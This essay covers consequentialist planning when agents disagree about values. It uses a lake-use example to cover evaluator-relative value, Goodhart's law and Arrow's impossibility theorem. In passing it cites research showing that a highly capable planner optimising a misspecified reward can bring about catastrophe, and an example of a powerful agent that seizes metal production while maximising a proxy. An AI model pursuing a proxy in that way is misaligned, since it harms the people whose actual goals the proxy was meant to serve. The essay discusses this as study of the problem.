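# Consequentialist planning when agents disagree about which states are good

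## What does a consequentialist planner need, and how can agents disagree?

A consequentialist planner scores the ways the world could turn out, then picks the plan with the best expected result. The planner can be a person, a town council or a computer program. In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its outcomes. Economics, decision theory and the design of AI systems use the same pattern of reasoning.

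Most large choices affect many agents, who often score the same outcomes differently. A planner meant to serve them all has to deal with these differences, a problem that doesn't seem to arise when only one agent's preferences matter. The obvious approach is to merge the agents' scores into a single score for each outcome. Whether that can work depends on what input the planner needs and what the agents disagree about.

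### The parts of a planner

A planner deciding the future of a lake can bring about four states: a protected lake, a tourist resort, a fish farm, or a mixed use of the shore and water. A *state* is a complete way the world could turn out, as far as it matters to the choice. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, count everything that follows from an act among its consequences, however late, and picture a decision as a point where the universe branches. The resort state therefore includes both the first summer's guests and the quality of the water forty years later.

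A *plan* is whatever the planner can choose, either a single act or a policy that specifies what to do in each situation. An *evaluation* is one agent's ranking or scoring of the states. Ordinal evaluations only order the states from best to worst, while cardinal evaluations also show how large the differences are. The *objective* is the scoring that the planner maximises. It can be one agent's evaluation or a *combined objective*, a single scoring built from several agents' evaluations by giving each agent's score a *weight*.

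Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put these parts into a compact form. They start from a set O of outcomes and a set Π of policies, which correspond to states and plans. An environment ρ gives, for every policy π, the probability ρ(o | π) of each outcome o. A reward function r: O → ℝ attaches a real number to each outcome. The planner then follows one rule:

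choose the π that maximises Σ ρ(o | π) × r(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes o.

The planner multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability under the plan, adds up the products, and picks the plan with the highest total. A plan with an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected score of 8, so the planner prefers a plan that is certain to bring an outcome worth 9. If several plans tie for the highest total, any of them is right, at least on the standard version of consequentialism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Plain Consequentialism.

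The reward function is consequentialist because its only input is the outcome, so two policies that lead to the same outcome earn the same reward. Marklund and colleagues contrast this with deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when developers train an AI system to imitate what people do. In ethics, Card and Smith describe deontological theories as constraints on which actions one may choose. Classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, instead holds that breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on the people it makes unhappy, and that the past act of promising does not directly matter.

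None of this determines which outcomes deserve high numbers. A consequentialist could hold, absurdly, that people ought to cause as much suffering as possible, or that each person ought to promote only his or her own interests (both examples are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*). Utilitarians add the claim that what counts is utility, such as happiness or well-being. Card and Smith write the most common form of this claim as v(s) = Σ wₑ(s), where wₑ(s) is the well-being of entity e in state s and the sum runs over every entity that counts. A planner can follow the maximising rule without using this sum to value states.

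### Four disagreements

Three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, live by the lake. Card and Smith say that reasonable people might differ on the relative value of outcomes, the likely effects of actions, and the weight of the distant future. This list needs some rearranging, because its first item combines what is good for a person with what is good overall, and because it leaves out disagreement about how to describe the outcomes.

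Ana and Ben may share a goal but disagree about what an action will do. Both may want clean water, for example, while Ben expects a resort to pay for a new sewage plant and Ana expects it to overload the old one. They disagree about the probabilities ρ, and evidence could in principle settle the matter, though in practice it may not. Card and Smith give the example of a legislator who writes rules for bank lending. Even if everybody agreed on the outcome they wanted, the banks would pursue their own interests within the letter of the law, and the result would be extremely hard to predict. The formal rule leaves out this difficulty because Card and Smith define their probabilities as the true ones, and Marklund and colleagues let their planner choose with knowledge of the true environment. A real planner has only estimates, which the residents may not share.

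The residents can also differ about what is good for themselves without anyone being mistaken. If a resort would give Ben a living and end Chloe's quiet mornings, they can agree that it would be good for him and bad for her. Their interests conflict, but they don't dispute any fact. People do misjudge their own good, but correcting those errors would not make their interests coincide. Card and Smith's sum allows for such conflicts because each entity has its own function wₑ.

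Suppose next that all three agree on what will happen and on how well each of them will fare. They may still rank the states differently, because they disagree about what is good overall. One of them cares about total well-being and another about how evenly the residents share it. Card and Smith point out that a plain sum treats two states with the same total as equally good, even when one is far more unequal. The three also disagree about whether the birds count as well as people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives happiness, freedom and the survival of the species as rival views of which consequences matter, and a consequentialist could hold any of them.

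Disagreement about how much the distant future matters is also mostly disagreement about values. Card and Smith model this weight with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies the value of a later state by γ once for each time step, so a benefit fifty steps away keeps about 61 percent of its weight when γ is 0.99 and about half of one percent when γ is 0.9. Two people with identical forecasts for the lake can therefore choose differently just because they discount the future at different rates.

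The remaining disagreement, which comes before any scoring, is about which features belong in the description of a state. Suppose the council once promised part of the shore to Ben's family. For Ben, a lake protected by breaking that promise and a lake protected when no promise was made are different states. A planner that lists only four uses of the lake can't distinguish them, whatever scores Ben assigns.

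The *Consequentialism* article counts the action itself among its overall consequences. On that reading, the description of a state can include a broken promise, and the planner can mark it down like any other bad feature. This weakens the contrast with deontology, since a consequentialist objective then ignores only the history that the description leaves out. Marklund and colleagues take the set O as given. In their example of an AI system that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole sequence of future observations, including test logs, so it already contains a good deal of history. The list of states is therefore not neutral, since whoever draws it up may have sided with some of the evaluators before anyone has given a score.

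A score alone does not show which of these disagreements lies behind it. If Ben gives the protected lake a 0, he may be reporting his own loss, or he may think the whole town would lose. The planner has to know which question each agent was answering before it combines their scores, because otherwise it may count the same loss twice. For example, if Ana's score already accounts for Ben's losses, adding Ben's score to hers counts those losses again.

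### Goodhart's law, and whose proxy a measure is

Planners rarely have direct access to anyone's evaluation. Instead they use a *proxy*, a measure such as a survey, a price or a count of visitors, which they optimise in place of what somebody really wants. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy.

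In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984. Earlier research had given grounds for confidence. According to Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a previous Bank of England paper had found that its equations fitted past movements in the money stock well enough to be a useful guide for policy.

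*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person text that reads as Goodhart's own account, describes how central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the total stock of money. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973 and 1974 could explain part of the damage, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

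At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes this as a throwaway joke based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The original law can fairly be read as a shrewd generalisation from a few cases. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 in the form most people now quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

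The account gives two reasons why the regularity should collapse. People affected by the target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities that set the target also want to report success, so they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the first reason to predictive models such as credit scores, where applicants can alter the data that the model uses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly, for several distinct ways in which people can push a metric until further optimisation is useless or harmful. All these cases involve *optimisation pressure*, which is how widely and how hard the planner searches for states that score highly. *Proxy failure* occurs when raising the proxy eventually lowers the thing it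 stood for.

The central banks Goodhart wrote about had one stated goal. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* describes the money supply as an intermediate target within a strategy against inflation, so the measure had a definite goal to track or fail to track. Recent formal work also works with a single intended goal. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, discusses attempts to separate the cases where optimising a proxy helps that goal from those where it harms it. Marklund and colleagues prove theorems that give conditions under which a very capable planner brings about catastrophe. They assume a single designer with a true reward function r*, which the planner's proxy r̂ only approximates.

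There is no single r* in the lake example. Suppose the planner measures its success in overnight stays. Even on the first day, before any pressure has distorted the figures, this may be a fair proxy for Ben and a very poor one for Chloe, so a rise in overnight stays could be success by his evaluation and failure by hers. Nobody can tell whether the proxy has failed until somebody specifies whose evaluation it was supposed to track.

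Even a measure designed to track the combined objective is tracking something the planner constructed, which for each resident is another proxy for what he or she wants. There are then two gaps, one between the measure and the combined objective, and another between that objective and each person's own evaluation. Better measurement narrows only the first gap.

### The lake in numbers

We can isolate the second gap by assuming that the planner knows every evaluation perfectly. Ana, Ben and Chloe each score the four states from 0 to 10, treating each state as certain to come about so that their forecasts don't affect the scores.

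| State | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected lake | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Tourist resort | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Fish farm | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Mixed use | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

The simplest combined objective adds the residents' scores with equal weight. The protected lake has the highest total, 18, so the planner picks it, even though Ben rates it lowest.

Impartiality partly justifies adding the columns with equal weights. Card and Smith report that most writers on consequentialism agree that an evaluation should not give arbitrary priority to particular individuals, and equal weights meet that condition. But they also say that impartiality is far from sufficient. The maximising rule can't justify the addition either, because it applies only once each state has a single number. Adding the columns also assumes that the scores are cardinal, that a point for Ana is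 worth as much as a point for Ben (an interpersonal comparison, in economists' terms), and that the four rows leave out nothing that matters to any of the three. Ben can therefore accept every score in the table and still question whether they should be added. Card and Smith conclude that consequentialism has no universally acceptable evaluation function, and that valuation is "inherently contested and political".

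## Is there a single good state to aim at when evaluators differ?

Justifying the addition of the residents' scores first requires answering an older question in ethics, which is whether one ranking of the four lake states is right for everybody. Some philosophers hold that it is, and that anyone who departs from it is mistaken. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that the right ranking can vary with the evaluator's position. Others hold that no ranking has special standing. The answer determines whether a planner who combines the scores is estimating a fact or settling a conflict.

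### One correct ranking

Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, calls a consequentialist morality evaluator-neutral if it gives every agent the same function to maximise and evaluator-relative if it gives different agents different functions. For example, an evaluator-relative morality might have Jones give extra weight to the welfare of Jones's children and Smith to that of Smith's. Philosophers also call value agent-neutral if it is the same from every agent's standpoint and agent-relative if it depends on whose standpoint one takes.

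Suppose Ana thinks the protected lake is best overall and Ben thinks the resort is. On the neutral view, at least one of them is wrong, though the view alone doesn't determine which. If Ben is wrong, his losses are still real, and the correct ranking can count them. Regan uses an example to separate a person's interests from moral goodness. Jones's hated uncle dies on the verge of discovering a cure for Alzheimer's disease and leaves Jones a fortune. The death serves Jones's interests, but that doesn't make it good.

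Neutrality also has a practical attraction. If all agents share one goal, nobody has to ask whose standpoint should guide an action, and Regan points out that their projects then need not conflict.

Everyday reactions fit the neutral view less well. In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity imagines two parents whose children compete for the same job. It makes sense for the successful candidate's parent to think the result is good and for the other parent to think it is bad, and neither seems mistaken. A defender of neutral value can reply that the parents differ only in whom they care about most, and that the result has a single value.

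### Sen's evaluator relativity

Sen set out his alternative in "Rights and Agency" (1982) and "Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation" (1983). As Regan reports, Sen drew an analogy with Mount Everest, which might be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Two people who made these claims would not contradict each other, and both could be objectively right. Sen proposed that the moral value of a state may similarly depend on position.

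The positions that matter here are people's roles in what happened. In *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) gives the example of Othello, who can't view the state in which Desdemona lies dead as other people can, because he killed her. Sen uses such cases to answer the objection that consequentialism can't explain why killing someone seems worse than failing to prevent a killing by a third person, since either way there is one victim and one killer. The objection assumes that a consequentialist must value the outcome from no particular position, and Sen sees no reason to accept that.

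The lake example is a milder case. Suppose the council promised Ben's family part of the shore, and Ana signed the promise. If the council protects the lake by breaking that promise, Ana, unlike Chloe, has broken her word. On Sen's view, Ana may properly rank the resulting state lower than Chloe does.

On this view, value varies with the evaluator's position, not with taste. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, quote the 1982 paper, which allows relativity "only to the extent that evaluators differ from each other in their respective positions". They also quote Sen's remark that people are not free to choose the position from which they evaluate. In the 1992 lecture, Sen adds that others in the same position should be able to confirm the observation. So if Chloe had signed the promise, she should share Ana's view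 of breaking it.

The test can also count against an evaluator. Sen considers a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills. Living there does not make the belief objective, because others can live in the same society and reject the belief. But the result depends on how fully a position is described. Sen concedes that if the description includes every personal peculiarity, even a subjective observation becomes objective from that position. Gilardone and Baujard warn that his definition may be trivial or circular.

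Regan doubts that the Everest analogy works. The mountain looks different from the south and the east because different patterns of light reach the eye. When Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones calls it terrible and Smith calls it a shame but not so bad. They are judging the same broken leg, and nothing in their case corresponds to the different patterns of light. The closest Regan can come to Sen's idea is that Jones ought to care more than Smith does, which is a different claim. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) similarly argues that evaluator relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning and not in the theory of value.

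Even if relative goodness makes sense, Regan thinks Jones still needs a reason to act on his own standpoint rather than Smith's. Jones knows that his act has good consequences from his standpoint and bad ones from Smith's. If the two standpoints have equal credentials, he can answer that one of them is his, but this only repeats which standpoint he has. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than his objections to other readings of Sen. The problem is more serious for a planner acting on behalf of both men, because the planner can't give even Jones's answer.

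### No privileged ranking

A relativist can drop Sen's requirement that differences in value follow differences in position. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, quotes a definition by Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton, on which a claim that something has intrinsic value is incomplete until it specifies for whom. Anti-realists deny that there are facts about value that could make a ranking correct. On one such view, Ana's and Ben's rankings express what they favour and don't describe anything.

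On these views, Ben's ranking can still be criticized if he has false beliefs about the sewage plant or his preferences are inconsistent. But once the residents agree on the facts and each has a consistent ranking, no further fact about value makes one of them right. Reflection might still lead them to the same ranking, and the planner could then use it because they agreed on it.

### Schroeder's objection

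Many defenders of relative value want to keep consequentialism while accepting *constraints*, which are duties not to do certain things even to prevent others from doing more of them. In Schroeder's example, Franz can prevent Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. Many people think he must not commit it.

Common sense forbids Franz to commit a murder even to prevent Hans and Jens from committing one each. A neutral consequentialist can't explain this by ranking murders below other deaths, because there are murders on both sides. Ranking Franz's murders as especially bad doesn't work either, since Hans would then have to commit murder to stop Franz, and common sense forbids that too. The proposed solution gives each man his own ranking, in which one murder by him is worse than two by the others. Under the resulting theory, which Schroeder calls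 Agent-Relative Teleology, each agent ought always to bring about the most of what is good relative to that agent.

The same method can turn other moral theories into consequentialist ones by ranking outcomes for each agent so that the acts the theory approves lead to the highest-ranked outcomes. James Dreier concluded that every moral view is consequentialist in this sense. Douglas Portmore argued that an agent-relative theory could respect constraints and still keep what makes consequentialism attractive, the idea that it can never be wrong to produce the best available state.

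Schroeder accepts that the rankings have the right structure, but asks what they rank. If "good relative to Franz" is just a name for whatever ordering yields the right verdicts, we could replace "good" with "orange" and have the same theory. But the idea that each of us should bring about whatever is most orange relative to us is not obviously appealing. For the theory to have the appeal of consequentialism, it needs a notion of relative goodness that we already understand and that resembles ordinary goodness.

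He considers two accounts of relative goodness. It can't be what is good *for* an agent, because keeping a promise can be right and still leave the agent worse off. Calling it what is good from the agent's point of view doesn't help either, if that means what the agent believes is good. Franz would then simply be wrong to think that a murder of his own is worse than anyone else's. *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* also separates relative goodness from what is good for a person. It defends the point-of-view reading, but grants that this reading still needs a positive account of what relative goodness is.

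The other difficulty, which Schroeder had already raised against Portmore in *Not So Promising After All* (2006), concerns the attractive idea that anyone may always pursue the best state. People who find this idea attractive take it to involve a single ranking of states for everyone. Under the relative theory, Franz must let two murders happen when he could have reduced the number to one. The theory therefore requires him to bring about a state that is worse by the neutral ranking, just as ordinary deontology would.

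Portmore, Thomas Hurka and Michael Smith reply by explaining both sorts of value through fitting attitudes. A state is good if it is fitting for everyone to desire it, and good relative to Franz if it is fitting for Franz to desire it. This would give the two notions a common structure and answer the charge that "good" is an empty label. Schroeder restates the proposal for comparisons and derives a contradiction:

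1. One state is better than another if and only if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it.
2. One state is better relative to Franz if and only if it is fitting for Franz to prefer it.
3. One murder is better than two, so it is fitting for everyone, including Franz, to prefer the state in which he murders.
4. That state is therefore better relative to Franz. The constraint needs the opposite.

One possible reply is to define neutral value by the preferences that are fitting for uninvolved bystanders. Portmore, in a passage Schroeder quotes, contrasts the agent's position with that of an innocent bystander. Step 3 would then no longer apply to Franz, because he is not a bystander. But neutral value would then be the value seen from one position among others, and its authority over Franz would need a separate defence. Schroeder argues that supporters of Agent-Relative Teleology have not justified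 the appeal they claim for it. He doesn't claim that the view is false, and he doesn't regard his argument as conclusive.

Other philosophers question whether constraints require agent-relative value. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues that constraints are logically consistent with a consequentialism that has only agent-neutral value. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, however, concludes that constraints don't fit any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value.

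A ranking of states can have the right form for a planner to use without giving anyone a reason to accept it. A programmer could encode almost any moral code as a reward function, and the planner would maximise it, so a state's place at the top of the ranking is no evidence that the state is good.

### What could a planner for many agents maximise?

If one ranking is correct, the planner should maximise according to its best estimate of that ranking. The residents' views may be evidence about it, and it may depend partly on their well-being, but none of them has a veto. The planner could be right to choose a state that all three rank second.

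On Sen's view, a planner that is an agent has a position too. A council that promised the shore to Ben's family has its own reason to rank a broken promise low, even if the residents don't care. To serve the residents, rather than maximise what ranks highest from its own position, the council would have to build what Sen calls a trans-positional view, which starts from particular positions and goes beyond them. He describes this as selective aggregation, with problems much like those of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings. An acceptable result may not exist, or may be ambiguous.

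The planner can avoid part of this difficulty by looking for changes that everyone ranks as improvements. Regan describes a case in which two fathers, each required to favour his own child, both do badly by their own standards. Suppose each father can give his own child a benefit of 2 or the other's child a benefit of 3, and each counts his own child's welfare double. Each father scores helping his own child at 4 and helping the other's at 3, so both favour their own. Each child then gets 2, and each father's total score is 6. If both had helped the other's child, each child would have got 3, and each father's total would have been 9. Regan uses the case against evaluator relativity, but it also shows that a planner acting for both fathers can do better by both rankings without deciding which is correct.

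According to the *Pareto principle*, which expresses the same idea, an option that every agent prefers to another must also rank higher in the combined ranking. The principle doesn't rule out any of the four states for the lake, because for every pair in the table, at least one resident prefers the first state and at least one prefers the second.

If no ranking is privileged, the planner can still maximise a combined objective, but somebody has to choose the weights, and no fact about value will show that the choice was correct. They would have to justify it in another way, such as by an agreement among the residents or a procedure the residents accept as fair. Even then, results by the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi limit how the evaluations can be combined.

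### Judgement or interest: Ben's zero

Ben's zero for the protected lake could be a judgement about the whole town or a report of his own loss. The planner can add up the table the same way in either case, but its reasons for doing so would differ.

If Ben's zero is a judgement, then on the neutral view Ana's 10, Ben's 0 and Chloe's 8 are three estimates of the same quantity. If their errors are independent and about equally large, averaging is a sensible way to estimate it, and the protected lake scores 6, just ahead of mixed use at about 5.7. Weights here measure reliability, so if Ben is a better judge than the others, his estimates should count for more. Doubling his weight gives the resort 6.5, mixed use 5.5 and the protected lake 4.5, so the planner would switch to the resort.

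Ben should also treat the other scores as evidence. After hearing Ana's and Chloe's reasons, he might raise his score from zero to six. If he doesn't, and the planner protects the lake, nobody owes him compensation for losing the argument.

Suppose instead that Ben's zero reflects his interests, because he would lose his living. Ana's and Chloe's high scores are then no evidence that he is wrong. A more accurate forecast won't remove his loss, and the planner has to weigh it against the others' gains. The weight given to Ben's score now depends on how much his loss counts compared with their gains, not on his skill as a judge. Compensating him makes sense, and doing so would create a new state to score.

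The number of people also matters differently for evidence than for losses. Ten neighbours who copied Ben's opinion from the same newspaper would add almost no evidence, while ten who would each lose their living would add ten losses.

A planner that confuses the two readings can do harm even with a sound statistical method. To limit the effect of an extreme score, it might use the middle score for each state instead of the average. The protected lake then gets 8, the resort 6, mixed use 5 and the fish farm 3. This is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of one bad estimate when the scores are judgements. But if they represent interests, the middle score does not reflect how badly the worst-off resident fares. Ben's score for the lake could drop from 0 to minus 100, and the middle score would still be 8.

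Sen's view suggests another reading, that Ben may be judging the state from his position as the person to whom the council made a promise. If so, his zero is not an error to average away, and it reflects more than lost income. Gilardone and Baujard argue that such judgements, rather than fixed preferences, matter for questions of justice, and that they change as people get more information and as their sentiments change. They present this as a reconstruction, since Sen never studied positional judgements as a separate concept. They also report that in 1977 Sen criticised using one general framework for all social choice problems and thought Arrow's unsuitable for combining interests.

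### Goodhart's law without one true value

Formal work on Goodhart's law usually assumes a single intended goal. Stuart Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* makes this explicit by starting with a true objective, a proxy, and the difference between them. In its example, the goal is for a factory to make true nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. As a powerful agent takes over more of the world's metal production, the proxy keeps rising while the number of true nails falls.

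If U is the true objective, V the proxy, π₀ some default plan and π_V the plan that maximises V, the harmful version of the law can be written as

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π_V],

where E[U | π] is the expected value of U under plan π. In words, maximising the proxy leaves the true objective lower than the default plan would have. Without U, the inequality has no meaning. A commenter on the post objects that we may have no access to U except through more measurements. If U is one person's sense of beauty, for instance, we can ask that person about paintings, but the answers are themselves a measurement.

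Steiner makes a more radical objection in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts about AI systems that learn human values. Steiner argues that people don't contain a single set of true values, so the problem goes beyond the difficulty of measuring values. The last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that even exact knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for different inferences about what that person wants.

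Suppose Chloe says she wants quiet mornings but spends most of them at the crowded fish market. We could model her as wanting quiet but having too little willpower to act on that desire, or as wanting company but not liking to admit it. To choose between these models, an observer has to decide what counts as a mistake and how much weight to give her words against her actions. Steiner holds that several such models can be acceptable at once, and that we don't have to treat them as rival guesses about one hidden truth. If so, it makes no sense to average them as evidence, just as it makes no sense to average people's interests as if they were judgements.

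The argument depends on the claim that no further fact determines which model is correct. A critic could reply that one model may be right even if several fit the same brain, or that a good theory of desire would rule out most of them. Steiner's case is stronger as an objection to a designer who assumes that a unique answer exists than as a proof that none does. The models may also have much in common; for example, no plausible model of Chloe implies that she wants a poisoned lake.

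Goodhart's law can survive without U if we measure failure against each agent's evaluation. Writing uᵢ for the evaluation of agent i, the proxy has failed that agent when

E[uᵢ | π₀] > E[uᵢ | π_V].

Suppose the shore is now in mixed use and would stay that way under the default plan. A planner that maximises overnight stays builds the resort. Maximising this proxy lowers Ana's score from 7 to 6 and Chloe's from 5 to 0, but raises Ben's from 5 to 10. The plain sum falls only from 17 to 16 because Ben's gain offsets Chloe's loss.

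This test requires an evaluation for each resident, but not a correct ranking for the town or any comparison between a point for Ben and a point for Chloe. Steiner's argument puts those individual evaluations in doubt. A planner could extend the test by scoring the resort on every acceptable model of Chloe. If she is worse off on all of them, the proxy has failed her. If the models disagree, the planner has to choose among them before calling the result a success or a failure for Chloe.

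## Can the separate evaluations be combined into one ranking?

Checking each resident's evaluation separately doesn't tell the planner which state to choose. For that it needs one ranking of all four. The least demanding way to build one is to ignore the sizes of the scores and keep only the order in which each resident places the states:

- Ana: protected lake, mixed use, resort, fish farm
- Ben: resort, mixed use, fish farm, protected lake
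- Chloe: fish farm, protected lake, mixed use, resort

Agents' rankings of states are easier to find out than their scores, and a planner that uses only the rankings never has to decide whether a point for Ben counts as much as a point for Chloe.

### Majorities that go in a circle

The planner could have the residents vote on the states two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the protected lake to the resort, Ana and Ben prefer the resort to the fish farm, and Ben and Chloe prefer the fish farm to the protected lake. Mixed use beats the resort and the fish farm but loses to the protected lake, which Ana and Chloe prefer. Every state loses to at least one other, so majority rule yields no best state, even though each resident has one.

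The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. In practice, the order of the votes can decide the result, so whoever sets the agenda can choose among the three options. If the council first compares the protected lake with the resort and then sets the winner against the fish farm, the fish farm wins. If it starts with the resort and the fish farm, the protected lake wins. If it starts with the fish farm and the protected lake, the resort wins.

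### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule might simply be a poor method. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could do better. Earlier writers had examined particular voting rules, but Arrow listed the properties a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions in what is now their standard form:

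- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: the combined ranking obeys the Pareto principle, so unanimous strict preferences prevail.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two states depends only on how each person ranks those two.

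Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two states to rank. Majority rule meets every condition except social ordering.

A common proof shows that one resident alone must be decisive. A group, which may be one person, is decisive if the combined ranking puts one state above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others think. By weak Pareto, the three residents together are decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.

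Suppose Ana and Ben form a decisive group. Both rank the resort above the fish farm, so the combined ranking does too. If the combined ranking puts the protected lake below the resort, Ben has prevailed against both of the others, because only he prefers the resort to the lake. Otherwise, the lake ranks at least as high as the resort and therefore above the fish farm. Ana has then prevailed against both of the others, because only she prefers the lake to the fish farm.

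By independence, if Ben wins here on the resort and the protected lake, he wins whenever he prefers the resort and the others prefer the protected lake. Suppose Ben ranks the resort first, the protected lake second and the fish farm third, while Ana and Chloe both rank the protected lake first. The resort beats the protected lake because Ben wins that pair, and the protected lake beats the fish farm because everybody agrees. The resort must then beat the fish farm, however Ana and Chloe rank those two, so Ben decides that pair as well. Repeating the argument gives him every pair, which makes him a dictator. In the other case, the same steps make Ana a dictator. If the smallest decisive group had all three members, we could split it in the same way by setting Ana against Ben and Chloe together.

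### What each escape gives up

Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to doubt, since a planner may know in advance that some rankings won't occur. If the only question were how many hotel beds to allow, each resident might have an ideal number and like other numbers less the further they were from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences like these, majority rule always produces a ranking, with the median voter's ideal first. The residents' preferences about the lake aren't single-peaked. If they were, the three states could be placed along a line so that nobody ranked the middle one last. But Ben ranks the protected lake last, Chloe the resort, and Ana the fish farm, so none of the three can be the middle one. Discussion might still bring the residents' rankings closer together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites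 empirical evidence that it sometimes does.

The planner could also weaken social ordering by not requiring ties to carry over. One state could then tie with a second, and the second with a third, even though the first beats the third. Allan Gibbard showed that every such method that keeps Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members overrule everyone else when they agree and can each veto any strict social preference. If the oligarchy included all three residents, the planner would have to call all four lake states equally good, because the residents are divided over every pair.

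Few people want to abandon weak Pareto, which Arrow thought "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together conflict with the idea that each person should have the final say within some private sphere. If we give up nondictatorship, the planner follows one person's ranking, say Ana's, and consults the others only when she is indifferent.

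The Borda count violates independence. With four states, it awards four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. The protected lake and mixed use tie on 8 points, ahead of the resort and the fish farm on 7. Suppose Ben moves the protected lake from just below the fish farm to just above it. The protected lake rises to 9 points and beats mixed use, although nobody has changed how they rank those two against each other. This looks arbitrary and gives voters a reason to misreport their rankings. But Gerry Mackie argues that an option on the ballot isn't irrelevant in any ordinary sense, so it is unclear why a method must ignore it.

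Paul Samuelson questioned why a planner that already knows the three rankings should use a method that also handles rankings nobody holds. The objection has force, because independence compares the results for different sets of rankings. Others answered with theorems about a single set of rankings, which replace independence with neutrality. Neutrality requires the same verdict on any two pairs of states that divide people in the same way, and this is hard to defend. One transfer might take money from rich Peter to feed poor Paul, and another might take money from poor Peter to enrich Paul. Paul favours both and Peter opposes both, so neutrality requires the same verdict on each. To tell the two cases apart, the planner needs to know how well off each man is, and their rankings don't contain that information.

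Grades give a little more information than orders. Ranking the states by their median grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of people is odd. But this requires people to mean the same thing by "good" and "poor". If each person has a different threshold, their grades carry no more information than their orders, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies.

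### Scores don't help without comparisons

Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal scores don't solve the problem unless the planner can compare them between people, even though such scores seem to contain far more information than orders.

A cardinal scale has no natural unit or zero, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we double all of Ben's scores or add 5 to each, his gains and losses keep the same proportions to one another. When nothing connects his scale with Chloe's, the combined ranking can't depend on which version of his scale the planner uses. But changing the unit and the zero can turn his 10 for the resort and 0 for the protected lake into 1 and 0, or into 900 and 899. For a single pair of states, only his preference between them stays the same under every such change. A third state could provide a reference for measuring how strong his preference is, but independence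 forbids the planner to use it when ranking that pair. The planner can therefore use only the order in which each agent ranks the states, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Giving Ben more weight has the same effect as changing his unit. The table shows the weighted totals for four sets of weights, each listed in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe.

| Weights | Protected lake | Resort | Fish farm | Mixed use |
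|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 18 | 26 | 16 | 22 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 42 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 27 |

With the residents' scores held fixed, the protected lake ranks first under equal weights, the resort if Ben counts double, and the fish farm if Chloe counts four times. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, mixed use narrowly beats the other three, which tie. Since every state is best under some set of positive weights, the planner can't use the scores to rule any of them out without first justifying the weights.

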